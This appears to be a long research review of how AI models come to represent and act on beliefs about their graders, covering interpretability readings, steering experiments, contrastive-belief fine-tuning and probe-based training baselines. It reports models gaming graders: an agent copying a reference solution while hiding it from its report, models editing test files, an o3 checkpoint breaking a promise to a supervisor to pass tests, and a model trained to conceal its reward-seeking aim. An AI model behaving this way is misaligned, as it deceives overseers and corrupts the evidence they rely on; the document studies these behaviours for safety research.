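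NLAs make false statements about the text at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce it. For example, an NLA describing a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements were right more often when they were about the general theme than about names or quotations, and when they recurred at several tokens than when they were isolated. Deleting a true statement from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

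These error rates cover only statements about the text, which can be checked directly. Nobody has a ground truth for statements about what the model was representing. If the same pattern holds for those statements, "this is a graded task" is more trustworthy than "this variable will mislead the checker" because it describes a theme. The verbalizer is also a capable language model. Given a hidden state that represents only a pointless declaration of compliance in a script, it might add the motive of fooling a checker, since that is the obvious reason to write one.

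One experiment suggests that NLAs can still pick up a belief about reward that affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained the formula

reward(x) = 0.2 × (x%2==0)

which gives 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. Without the formula, Opus always gave an odd number. With it, Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into hidden states. They then steered Opus at that one token with the difference between the two. Opus gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after steering with a random vector.

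Neither version of the description specified which number Opus should write, so the edit probably changed what Opus represented about the reward. Raising the amount in the formula also made Opus write even numbers more often, an effect that the work on the value axis did not test for. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and sampling, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The prompt also stated the reward, whereas a model in training usually has to infer what its grader rewards.

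### Fifty tokens per episode

The main study of grader awareness is in the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, though Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. Anthropic studied another version of the model and warns that its differences from the final Mythos 5 could significantly change the results. The findings are therefore better evidence about what this kind of training can produce than about the released model.

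The study covered coding environments, which are families of training tasks that share a setting and scoring method. Anthropic had classified some of them as high-risk for "grader hacking", where a model gets more reward by exploiting a language-model judge. It based this on the environments' prompts and objectives, among other factors.

From each episode, the researchers picked 50 random tokens of the model's output, ran the NLA on the hidden states there, and judged whether each description showed awareness of a grader. In a second pass, a Claude model received the descriptions that did, the nearby text, and a summary of the episode and its environment. It decided whether the episode as a whole showed unspoken grader awareness, and if so, which of two kinds:

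- Nominal awareness means that the hidden states represent the existence of a grader.
- Exploitative awareness means that the model also seems to be considering how the grader will interpret its actions.

A case from the company's general monitoring comes close to the exploitative kind. A coding agent was working in a repository whose history contained the reference solution, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the task was graded and that the reference existed. It then followed the reference but justified the choice as ordinary engineering. At that point, the NLA described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not like matching the grader. The agent's final report to the user mentioned neither the reference nor the repository's history.

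Nominal awareness doesn't involve predicting the score. Exploitative awareness comes closer, since it involves some idea of what the grader rewards, but it is not an estimate of a partial answer's value. Anthropic compared awareness across environments and stages of training, but did not test whether it predicted the scores of individual episodes.

The second pass is important because false mentions can accumulate over 50 sampled tokens. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a grader at 1% of tokens, independently each time, about 40% of episodes would contain at least one false mention. Sampling can also miss real awareness that is present at only a few tokens. If it is present at 1% of an episode's tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, because each description is about 500 tokens long. Even 50 descriptions take about 25,000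 tokens per episode.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar procedure to measure evaluation awareness. Two of them agreed with their automated judge on 97% of 186 descriptions, which shows that the judge classified the descriptions correctly but doesn't show that the descriptions were true. They also warn that the rates are useful only for comparing conditions, because an episode counts as aware if even one sampled token does. A rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance that it is being tested.

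### Where the awareness appeared

Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. This suggests that the model being trained picks up real information about how its work will be scored. But the Claude model in the second pass could identify which environment each episode came from. If the summary made clear that a language model judged the work, this Claude model may have been more likely to report exploitation in those episodes. Repeating the second pass without the summary would show how much this affected the results.

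A second method used contrastive vectors instead of an NLA. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of five longer versions. The shortest added only that the assistant was in a training episode. Three others added that it would be graded on correctness, on style, or on style by a language-model judge, and the last described a style that explicitly exploited such a judge. Each contrastive vector was the difference between the hidden states for a longer version and the plain phrase. The researchers then took the hidden states at the same 50 tokens, subtracted the average of all the hidden states they had collected, and measured the cosine similarity of the results with each vector.

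The cosines were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Topic could explain this difference, since tasks that reward a particular style probably contain more language about style. The comparison within the high-risk environments is more useful. There, episodes that the NLA method had classed as aware had higher cosines than the other episodes. Topic can still vary between episodes in the same environment, but the agreement between the two measures makes it less likely that the NLA's mentions of graders were spurious.

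The weight this agreement deserves depends on how well such vectors work, and results on evaluation awareness are discouraging. Anthropic found only weak correlations between its NLA and vector measures of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5. Test scenarios built from real coding sessions scored about the same as actual use on the vector measures but markedly higher on the NLA measure. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested vectors against a known label by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a symbol to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. At the best position in the prompt, four contrastive directions, including one from an earlier Anthropic card, predicted the symbol with median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56, close to chance. The best trained probe reached 0.66. The study did not include NLAs, and recognising an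 evaluation is not the same as expecting a grader, but the results are a reason not to treat agreement with a contrastive vector as confirmation.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not find grader awareness in either Mythos Preview or the version of Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that the dictionary may lack a suitable feature, or that its method of interpreting features may be inadequate, because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts. An experiment with a deliberately misaligned model makes this plausible. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an NLA and an SAE for this model on general text. The NLA directly described the idea of reward-model bias, while the SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for that idea.

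But the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained that model's knowledge of those biases. That helps an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, but is less helpful for finding out what a particular hidden state contains. A verbalizer copied from a model trained on graded coding tasks might likewise associate such tasks with graders, and mention a grader even when the hidden state contains no information about one.

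### Growth over training

Grader awareness increased over training in the high-risk environments, and the nominal kind rose more than the exploitative kind. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning, and looked for references to guidelines or instructions that did not exist in the task, also flagged more episodes in these environments as training went on. It flagged far fewer than the NLA did.

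An NLA trained on one snapshot of a model may be less accurate on others, which could create a false trend. That probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the text monitor doesn't use hidden states and the increase was mainly in the high-risk environments.

The cause of the increase is less certain. If awareness of the judge helps the model score higher, reinforcement learning should strengthen that awareness. The model may also have become better at recognising environments it had seen many times. The larger rise in nominal awareness fits recognition somewhat better, since a model that recognises a training task can infer that a grader exists, but not how to score well. Anthropic concludes that its training encourages the awareness. To check this, one could train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with a language-model judge and one with only tests of the code. Recognition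 should grow in both copies, but awareness that helps the model score higher with the judge should grow only in the first.

### Steering against grader awareness

Anthropic next tested whether the awareness changes what the model does. It built three steering vectors from the plain phrase about writing code and three longer ones. The longer phrases described an assistant that would be graded, an assistant that was exploiting its language-model judge, and a style that explicitly exploited the judge. The researchers suppressed each direction at every layer while the model worked on a random sample of tasks from the high-risk environments. They kept the strength low enough to barely reduce output quality.

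They counted three habits in the text that the model wrote for users:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct, which Anthropic calls "virtue signaling"
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

Suppressing grader awareness made these habits less common. It also lowered the behavioural reward, the part of the score that depends on how the model conducts itself. The vector most specifically about exploiting the judge lowered this reward the most. The researchers did not measure other effects, but their impression was that steering mainly changed how the model presented its work rather than how it solved the task.

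This is the best evidence in the study that the representation affects the model's behaviour. If it were an unused by-product of recognising the environment, it would not affect the habits or the reward. The effects on both are also consistent with the model having learned what the judge rewards and doing more of it when it represents a judge.

The vectors may contain more than the model's representation of graders. The vector that mentions a style for exploiting the judge may include the style itself. Subtracting it could then remove the habits directly, whatever the model represents about graders, which could also explain why the most specific vector lowered the reward most. The vector that mentions only grading avoids this problem, so its effects deserve the most weight, but it may also be mixed with something else. Anthropic notes that one of its evaluation-awareness vectors may also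 make a model more conversational and friendly. Subtracting the grading vector might similarly make the model more casual, and a more casual model would probably make fewer statements about following instructions.

The researchers built only one control vector, from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station. A single control gives little idea of how much the habits vary under irrelevant steering. The card's experiments on evaluation awareness used five controls, and some changed misaligned behaviour about as much as the strongest evaluation vector did. Several controls about coding style, such as "writing code formally" against "writing code casually", would be more informative than sentences about trains. Running the NLA on the steered episodes would also help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness and found that the NLA's readings fell when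 they steered against it.

### Deployment, and prompts that resemble it

The NLA method detected little grader awareness in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding. Something about the training environments, and not coding alone, evidently triggers this awareness.

However, a low reading doesn't prove that the awareness is absent. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found less awareness with the NLA than in the text. Even tokens right next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. Real use also differs from training in many other ways, including the kinds of task and the way people write.

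For a closer comparison, Anthropic edited training prompts to resemble real use by rewriting the user's messages and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but measured awareness fell only modestly. If awareness were the only cause of the habits, they should have changed little too. Anthropic concludes that other features of the training prompts also influence the habits.

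That conclusion is reasonable, but the measure may have hidden a larger change in awareness. Suppose the edits cut the share of tokens with grader awareness from 20% to 10%. Fifty random tokens would still include at least one such token in more than 99% of episodes, so a yes-or-no verdict per episode would hardly change. Comparing the average number of these tokens would avoid this problem.

### How worrying the findings are

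Anthropic considers two ways that grader awareness could do harm. First, behaviour rewarded in training might not carry over to real use, because the model behaves that way only when it represents a grader. Second, the model might learn a general tendency to exploit whatever measures its success, against the spirit of the task. The company says it has some evidence of the first effect, but mainly in superficial habits that are "not even obviously desirable". It has no direct evidence for or against the second.

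Anthropic interprets the results as no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but says excessive grader awareness needs monitoring because it could affect how training carries over to deployment. It did not change the training process in direct response to concerns about grader awareness. Much of this is persuasive. The model's work really is graded in training, so representing a grader is accurate and not in itself a sign of bad intent. Suppressing the representation also produced no severe increase in misaligned behaviour.

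The same habits could also be a cause for worry. A supervisor would ordinarily see careful work in a model that flags judgment calls and confirms that it has followed instructions. If the model does these things partly because it represents a judge, they are weaker evidence of care. The declaration in the Mythos Preview script is an extreme example, since it was false. Mythos 5's statements may all have been accurate, but the steering experiment did not test this. It would be useful to know whether the model claims to have followed instructions as often when it hasn't as when it has.

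The awareness also mostly goes unwritten, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches little of it. Some of the model's visible behavior in training looked aimed at the grader. In a broad review of several hundred thousand training episodes, Anthropic found cases where the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In others, its assumptions about the grader led it to present an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Earlier models had done the same. The review found no sign of unexpected long-term goals, and any clear deception it found was at least roughly aimed at solving the task.

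Anthropic argues that a general tendency to exploit graders would probably have appeared in its alignment tests, unless the model behaved differently because it recognised them as tests. Some evidence supports that exception. When the researchers suppressed a direction derived from descriptions of agents that behave differently when observed, the model mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify and in bypassing approval steps. These changes were modest and don't suggest that the tests missed anything dramatic, but the tests may have understated how readily the model takes shortcuts.

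For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything about graders.

Anthropic mentions an experiment that would bear directly on the disputed point: steering the model *towards* grader awareness to see whether it exploits more loopholes. The best tasks for this would have an honest solution and an easy shortcut that a grader would miss. If the model took the shortcut more often, there would be much more reason to worry about a general tendency. If it only added more declarations of good conduct, Anthropic's reading would look right, at least for this version of the model. Another approach is to change what the model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour follows, which researchers have tried on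 checkpoints of OpenAI's o3.

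## Testing whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

Anthropic used steering vectors to suppress the representation of a grader in a version of Mythos 5. This changed the model's behaviour, but the vectors may have removed more than a belief about grading. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, tried to change only the belief by giving copies of one model opposite beliefs about what their grader rewards. They then compared how the copies behaved.

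*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents a grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. A high score doesn't make a model reward-seeking. In a boat-racing game, one early agent circled endlessly through targets that gave points and never finished the race, but it had no concept of a grader. Representing a grader, as versions of Claude do in training, isn't enough either, because the model may not act on that representation. The paper also separates reward-seeking from reward hacking, since a model could learn to mark difficult tests as skipped out of habit, without reasoning about rewards.

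When the developer's wishes and the grader's criteria agree, a model that follows one behaves the same as a model that follows the other. Experimenters therefore need a case where the two conflict, and the model has to believe that they do.

### Why a note in the prompt failed

The easiest way to create such a conflict is to describe it in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues did this with short Python tasks, adding a note that the grader rewarded, for example, double quotes while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They tested an early and a late checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Both shifted towards the grader's style, but the shift didn't consistently grow with training. In five other prompt-based tests, the early checkpoint looked more reward-seeking in two, the late one in two, and they tied in one.

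When the user's message described the conflict, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader over the two rival authorities by 19 and 40 percentage points. When the experimenters added a single line labelling the task "subtle_bug", the model went slightly against the grader, by 9 and 5 points.

The researchers' main explanation is that an explicit conflict between authorities looks like a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that the stated preference was a trap. If a model goes against the stated grader's preference to get the approval of whoever wrote the test, this method would score it as the opposite of reward-seeking, even though it is seeking approval.

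### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the beliefs into the model's weights using synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents written as though some claim were true. They began with a description of an imaginary world, such as one where OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. A language model broke the description into facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. Another 4,600 documents described a rival authority that preferred ordinary loops.

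The researchers trained one copy of the model on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what the authorities wanted but never how AI models behaved, because a copy might otherwise imitate the models in them. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, with prompts that mentioned no one's preferences, and the researchers counted how often each copy used comprehensions.

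The researchers used three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and code that handles errors or stops when one occurs. They compared the grader with users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law that they expected to matter little.

Call the grader G, the rival authority D, a style *f* and its opposite ¬*f*. R(G_f, D_¬f) is the share of responses in style *f* from the copy that learned that the grader prefers *f* and the rival prefers the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

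Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

Suppose one copy uses double quotes in 80% of responses when the grader prefers them, and the other uses them in 40% when the rival prefers them. The odds are 4 to 1 for the first copy and 2 to 3 for the second, a ratio of 6, so Δ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79. A positive Δ means that behaviour follows the grader's preference more than the rival's.

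The researchers measure the change in log-odds rather than the simpler difference in percentages, which has little room to grow when a model already uses one style nearly always. In log-odds, a rise from 94.3% to 99% counts as much as the rise from 40% to 80%, because both multiply the odds by six. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would give an infinite result, so the researchers add one imaginary response of each style before calculating.

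A gap of zero could mean that the model gives both authorities equal weight, or that it never recalls the documents while writing code. Højmark and colleagues say they had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable effects, so a null result on a new model could just mean that the training didn't work.

### Why one authority was not enough

The researchers first tested documents about one authority at a time, which gave misleading results. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU law requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that leadership must care about complying with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. Models trained to serve other authorities made similar inferences, and the shift in style was about the same whichever authority the documents described.

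Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model whose only goal is to help users might reasonably predict that users like what graders reward. Giving the grader and its rival opposite preferences is meant to prevent that prediction.

To check the new method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to serve the grader, users or leadership. They told the model to act for one authority in situations where all three disagreed, and kept the cases where it complied. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to present serving that authority as its own aim, and trained on the result. On the short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority in every comparison. For the grader-serving version, for example, the grader led users by 81 percentage points on comprehensions.

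Training a version to serve users only partly worked. On three of the four sets of tasks, its average gap slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers blame its training, which they describe as the least robust of the three, and note that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. When asked directly whom it served, this version named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own targets 99% and 94% of the time. But in new cases from the environment used for its training, it acted for users 72% of the time, slightly more often than the other two acted for their targets. It may have served users well in familiar situations and less well elsewhere.

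However, this version moved towards users on all four sets of tasks compared with the original gpt-oss-120b. The method therefore seems better at detecting that a model has changed than at identifying which authority it ultimately serves.

### Coding style over the course of o3's training

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether o3's behaviour changed during training. They took four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, every style choice and both directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

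On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew during training, while the gaps among those three changed much less. The researchers estimated the probability of growth at 1.000 in all three comparisons. Results for individual tasks were more mixed. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader's gap over users had grown was only 0.17.

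The figure of 1.000 accounts for chance variation in the responses but not in the fine-tuning. Each comparison of two authorities at one checkpoint uses six fine-tuned copies, and the same six did all 14 sets of tasks, so a quirk in one copy could affect every set. When the researchers repeated one fine-tuning run five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions varied only from 82% to 86%, which is reassuring, although the five runs shared most of their documents. The rise against all three rivals also makes a fluke less likely.

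A more serious doubt is that the model may not recall the rivals' preferences while it works. On the four main sets of tasks, o3's written reasoning sometimes mentioned the grader's preference but almost never a rival's. If the model recalls only that graders reward single quotes, it can again infer that users must like them, and belief transfer is again a possible explanation. The small gaps between the other authorities are also less informative than they look, because a model that recalls neither authority's preference will show no gap.

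The researchers partly answered this by asking the o3 checkpoints directly, and the models usually knew both preferences. What a model recalls may also depend on whom it serves. The version of gpt-oss-120b that served leadership correctly stated the EU law's preference only 27% of the time after training on both authorities, but 100% of the time after training on the EU documents alone. So o3's focus on the grader could be part of the disposition the researchers wanted to measure. It could also come from the coding task, which may bring a code grader to mind more readily than a company's executives. The researchers suggest replacing the rival with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding, but have not run that test.

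The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often than the early one, even in reasoning of similar length. When the researchers kept only the responses that recalled a preference correctly, the grader's advantage still grew on average. But on the ten tasks added to the original four, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses did so, so this check can't rule out that much of the growth came from better recall.

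### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

Style choices are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership requires honesty. In the other, the grader requires honesty and leadership wants the task finished.

The test was a coding task that required a restricted file-editing tool. To get permission to use the tool, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise, with the difference converted to log-odds.

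| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it less honest. Nearly all the change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A demand for honesty from the grader cut its broken promises by nearly 80 percentage points, while the same demand from leadership barely changed its behaviour.

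This is the study's best evidence of reward-seeking. The 78-point difference is far larger than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, and the same pattern appeared in a task where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. However, the documents described situations much like the promise task, which probably made the documents easy to recall. Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty only by setting the grader against leadership. Setting users against leadership as well would show whether the late checkpoint had become more responsive to the grader in particular or to any authority other than leadership.

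In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled both preferences. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It reasoned that the unit tests would fail, made the promise and broke it. Belief transfer can't explain this case, because the model had just recalled that leadership treated a broken commitment as a failure. The model also predicted, in plain words, a grader's verdict on an answer it had not yet given.

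### Models that had learned to cheat on tests

If the method works, it should find more reward-seeking in models that learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two such models, made from gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood had trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files.

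On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more strongly than Kimi did, which is consistent with its larger rise. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something more general than a single way to cheat. When the experimenters asked the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b which style users preferred, it gave no usable answer 24% of the time, often because it had tried to look for the answer in a repository or website it couldn't access.

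The comparison doesn't show that learning to cheat caused the increase. The cheating models had also received more reinforcement learning on coding tasks with tests than the originals, and o3's gap grew during ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison lacks a control model given the same amount of training, but with tests it can't edit.

The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b shows that unfinished checkpoints aren't the only models that lean towards the grader. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Højmark and colleagues noted that this model had already been through safety training.

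### The method's limits

The rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues don't know whether it would hold for long projects, where the models recall the beliefs from the documents less reliably. They compared only a few authorities, so one they left out, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, might influence the models more than the grader does. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways unrelated to the documents, and the researchers did not check this broadly.

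The method also depends on the model not noticing that its new beliefs are false. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for signs of suspicion and found one case in which a model considered that the information about the grader might be a "red herring". The search couldn't detect doubts that a model didn't write down. Højmark expects training on fake documents may stop working on more capable models, which will be better at spotting claims that don't fit the rest of what they know.

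### Beliefs about a judge without a measured forecast

These experiments show that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes its grader will approve, but not that the model keeps an estimate of that approval as it writes. The same LessWrong commenter pointed out that the study is behavioural and doesn't look inside the models. A model that has learned that graders like single quotes can use them throughout a program without estimating the program's score.

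This method could be combined with the probes and directions in earlier sections, since the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the invented documents are both public. Researchers could train two copies with opposite beliefs about quotation marks and have both read the same half-written program. If a signal for expected success rose at a single quote in one copy and fell in the other, the identical text couldn't explain the difference. Familiarity with single quotes couldn't easily explain it either, since both copies would have read documents in favour of each style.

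The closest existing evidence about internals comes from models like the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that learned to exploit reward models' supposed bias towards recipes containing chocolate. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained such a model on documents describing 52 supposed biases, taught it to hide that it exploited them, and then had four teams of people investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B using the same documents in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

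After the documents, the researchers gave the model preference training on pairs of replies, favouring the reply that exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of this stage, but the model began to exploit those more often too. It had apparently learned to act on its beliefs about the judge in general, as well as the particular habits that training rewarded. But the researchers had no second copy of the model with the opposite beliefs for comparison, so the model might instead have learned to include whatever the documents mentioned.

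After a final stage of training taught the model to conceal its aim, it almost never revealed that aim when questioned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a trained add-on that gets models to report their learned behaviours. With it, the rebuilt model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours but never reported trying to score well with reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026) recovered more of the behaviours' common theme by comparing the token scores of models before and after fine-tuning. The words that stood out included "chocolate" and, near the top, "AI", which fits a set of beliefs about AI reward models.

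Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They looked at the 20 features that were most active across the training prompts. One was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote. The same feature was active on the documents' descriptions of the biases, which suggests that the model had connected these unrelated habits to what it had read about reward models.

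The feature may forecast approval, because it rises as the model writes something it expects a judge to like. But the researchers didn't steer the feature, so nobody knows whether the model used it. In the original Llama model, it responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, including machine learning. It could therefore indicate that text resembles the documents rather than predict its score.

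Some of the listed biases are dislikes, so they can help test whether the feature forecasts approval or marks topics from the documents. One document claimed, for instance, that reward models penalise a certain variable type in the programming language Kotlin. Experimenters could insert that type into the model's code and read the feature at that point. The feature should fall if it forecasts approval, but rise, as it does for a film recommendation, if it marks topics.

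## Using the signal for search, training and monitoring

Developers can use a model's internal signal of expected success even if the model itself does not use it. Zhang and colleagues used a probe for such a signal to stop a model's reasoning early. A similar probe can also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

### A baseline for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning samples an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, scores it, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. With a score *r* and a baseline *b*, each answer changes the weights in proportion to

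(r − b) ∇log π(y|x)

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of the answer y. The baseline is ideally the prompt's value, which is the expected score on that prompt.

Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time. Without a baseline, a right answer has a multiplier of 1 and a wrong one has a multiplier of 0. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 leaves a right answer with a multiplier of only 0.1, because it was expected, and a wrong one with −0.9. The average squared multiplier falls from 0.9 to 0.09, so the updates vary much less from one sample to the next.

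Subtracting a baseline from the score doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely, and the effect of subtracting the same number from every score averages out to zero. This stops being true if the baseline depends on the answer being scored. If the baseline perfectly predicted each answer's score, every update would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

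Good baselines are usually expensive. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a critic that is typically as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic, but it samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average score. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, point out a drawback of large groups. If a batch has B answers, with *m* for each prompt, the variance of the average update is

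(Σ_w + m·Σ_b) / B

where Σ_w is the variation among answers to the same prompt and Σ_b is the variation between prompts. For a fixed B, a larger *m* means fewer different prompts and noisier updates.

The POISE method needs only two answers per prompt and replaces the critic with a linear probe. The probe reads the model's hidden states near the end of the prompt and near the end of its reasoning, along with the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model was as it wrote. The probe predicts each answer's score from the other answer's readings and uses that prediction as the baseline, so no baseline depends on the answer it applies to.

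Choi and colleagues trained two models on tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and programs checked the answers. The table gives the average score on 17 benchmarks. RLOO uses the other answer's actual score as the baseline, and DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
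| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE's lead over PPO is less than one point on both models, and it would take repeated training runs to tell whether the lead is real. Matching PPO without a second large network would still be useful. The claim is also stronger than it was in May 2026, when the first version of *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* reported that POISE matched DAPO on mathematics with less compute.

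The probe is trained to predict how other attempts at the same prompt turned out, so it estimates the value of the prompt, not of a partial answer. Here the probe should measure difficulty, which was a confound in the experiments on self-assessment.

Hidden states also improve this estimate only modestly. On mathematics problems, the full probe's predictions for Qwen3-4B had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's success rate over eight attempts, compared with 0.78 for entropy alone. The correlation was 0.82 for hidden states from the reasoning and 0.57 for those from the prompt.

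Choi and colleagues also compared the probe with a separately trained critic as large as the model. The probe's predictions had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but the critic was given only the prompt, while the probe also received an attempt at answering it. For Qwen3-4B on problems from the same mathematics collection, the critic's correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.57 for a probe given only the prompt. Much of the probe's advantage therefore seems to come from having an attempt to work from.

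One experiment confirms that an answer's baseline must not depend on that answer. Qwen3-4B averaged 40.7% on seven mathematics competitions after training with baselines taken from each answer's own hidden states, compared with 50.1% after training with the normal version of POISE.

All the scores in these experiments came from programs that check answers. Choi and colleagues leave open whether the method works when a language model does the judging, in which case the probe would learn to forecast that model's approval. Nikulkov tried something similar with a reward model that forecasts its own final score. The same model served as both judge and critic in PPO, which cut peak memory use by 27%. In validation, the resulting answers got reward-model scores comparable to those from ordinary PPO.

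### Choosing among partial answers

A value estimate can also guide search, as when Xu and colleagues used their dopamine probe to choose among possible next steps. The usual scorer is a process reward model, a separate network that has to read every candidate. *Internal Value Functions* (2025) instead uses the hidden states to predict how likely a partial answer is to end correctly. The language model has already computed those states, so this method takes much less computation than a process reward model, and it did as well or better on difficult reasoning benchmarks.

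Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, trained a probe to estimate whether each reasoning step is credible. This differs slightly from predicting value, because a credible step can still lead to a dead end and a model can recover from a bad one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did predict value, but with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces.

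A signal that works well for choosing among finished attempts can be almost useless partway through them. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles where the goal is to make a target number from a few given ones. A probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98 at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, but only 0.56 at random points within the reasoning. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, but it would have been little help in deciding which attempts to abandon halfway.

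The low score may be partly due to the puzzle. A model that tries one combination after another can succeed on its next try regardless of its earlier ones, so halfway through, the outcome may still depend mostly on luck, which no estimator could predict. But the score could also be low because the probe fails to extract useful information that the partial answer contains.

### Value estimates with other attempts in view

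*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, from November 2026, helps separate these explanations. Its critic is a copy of Qwen3-1.7B that estimates the value of a partial answer, given up to 31 other scored attempts at the same problem. A second critic had the same training but received only the problem and the partial answer.

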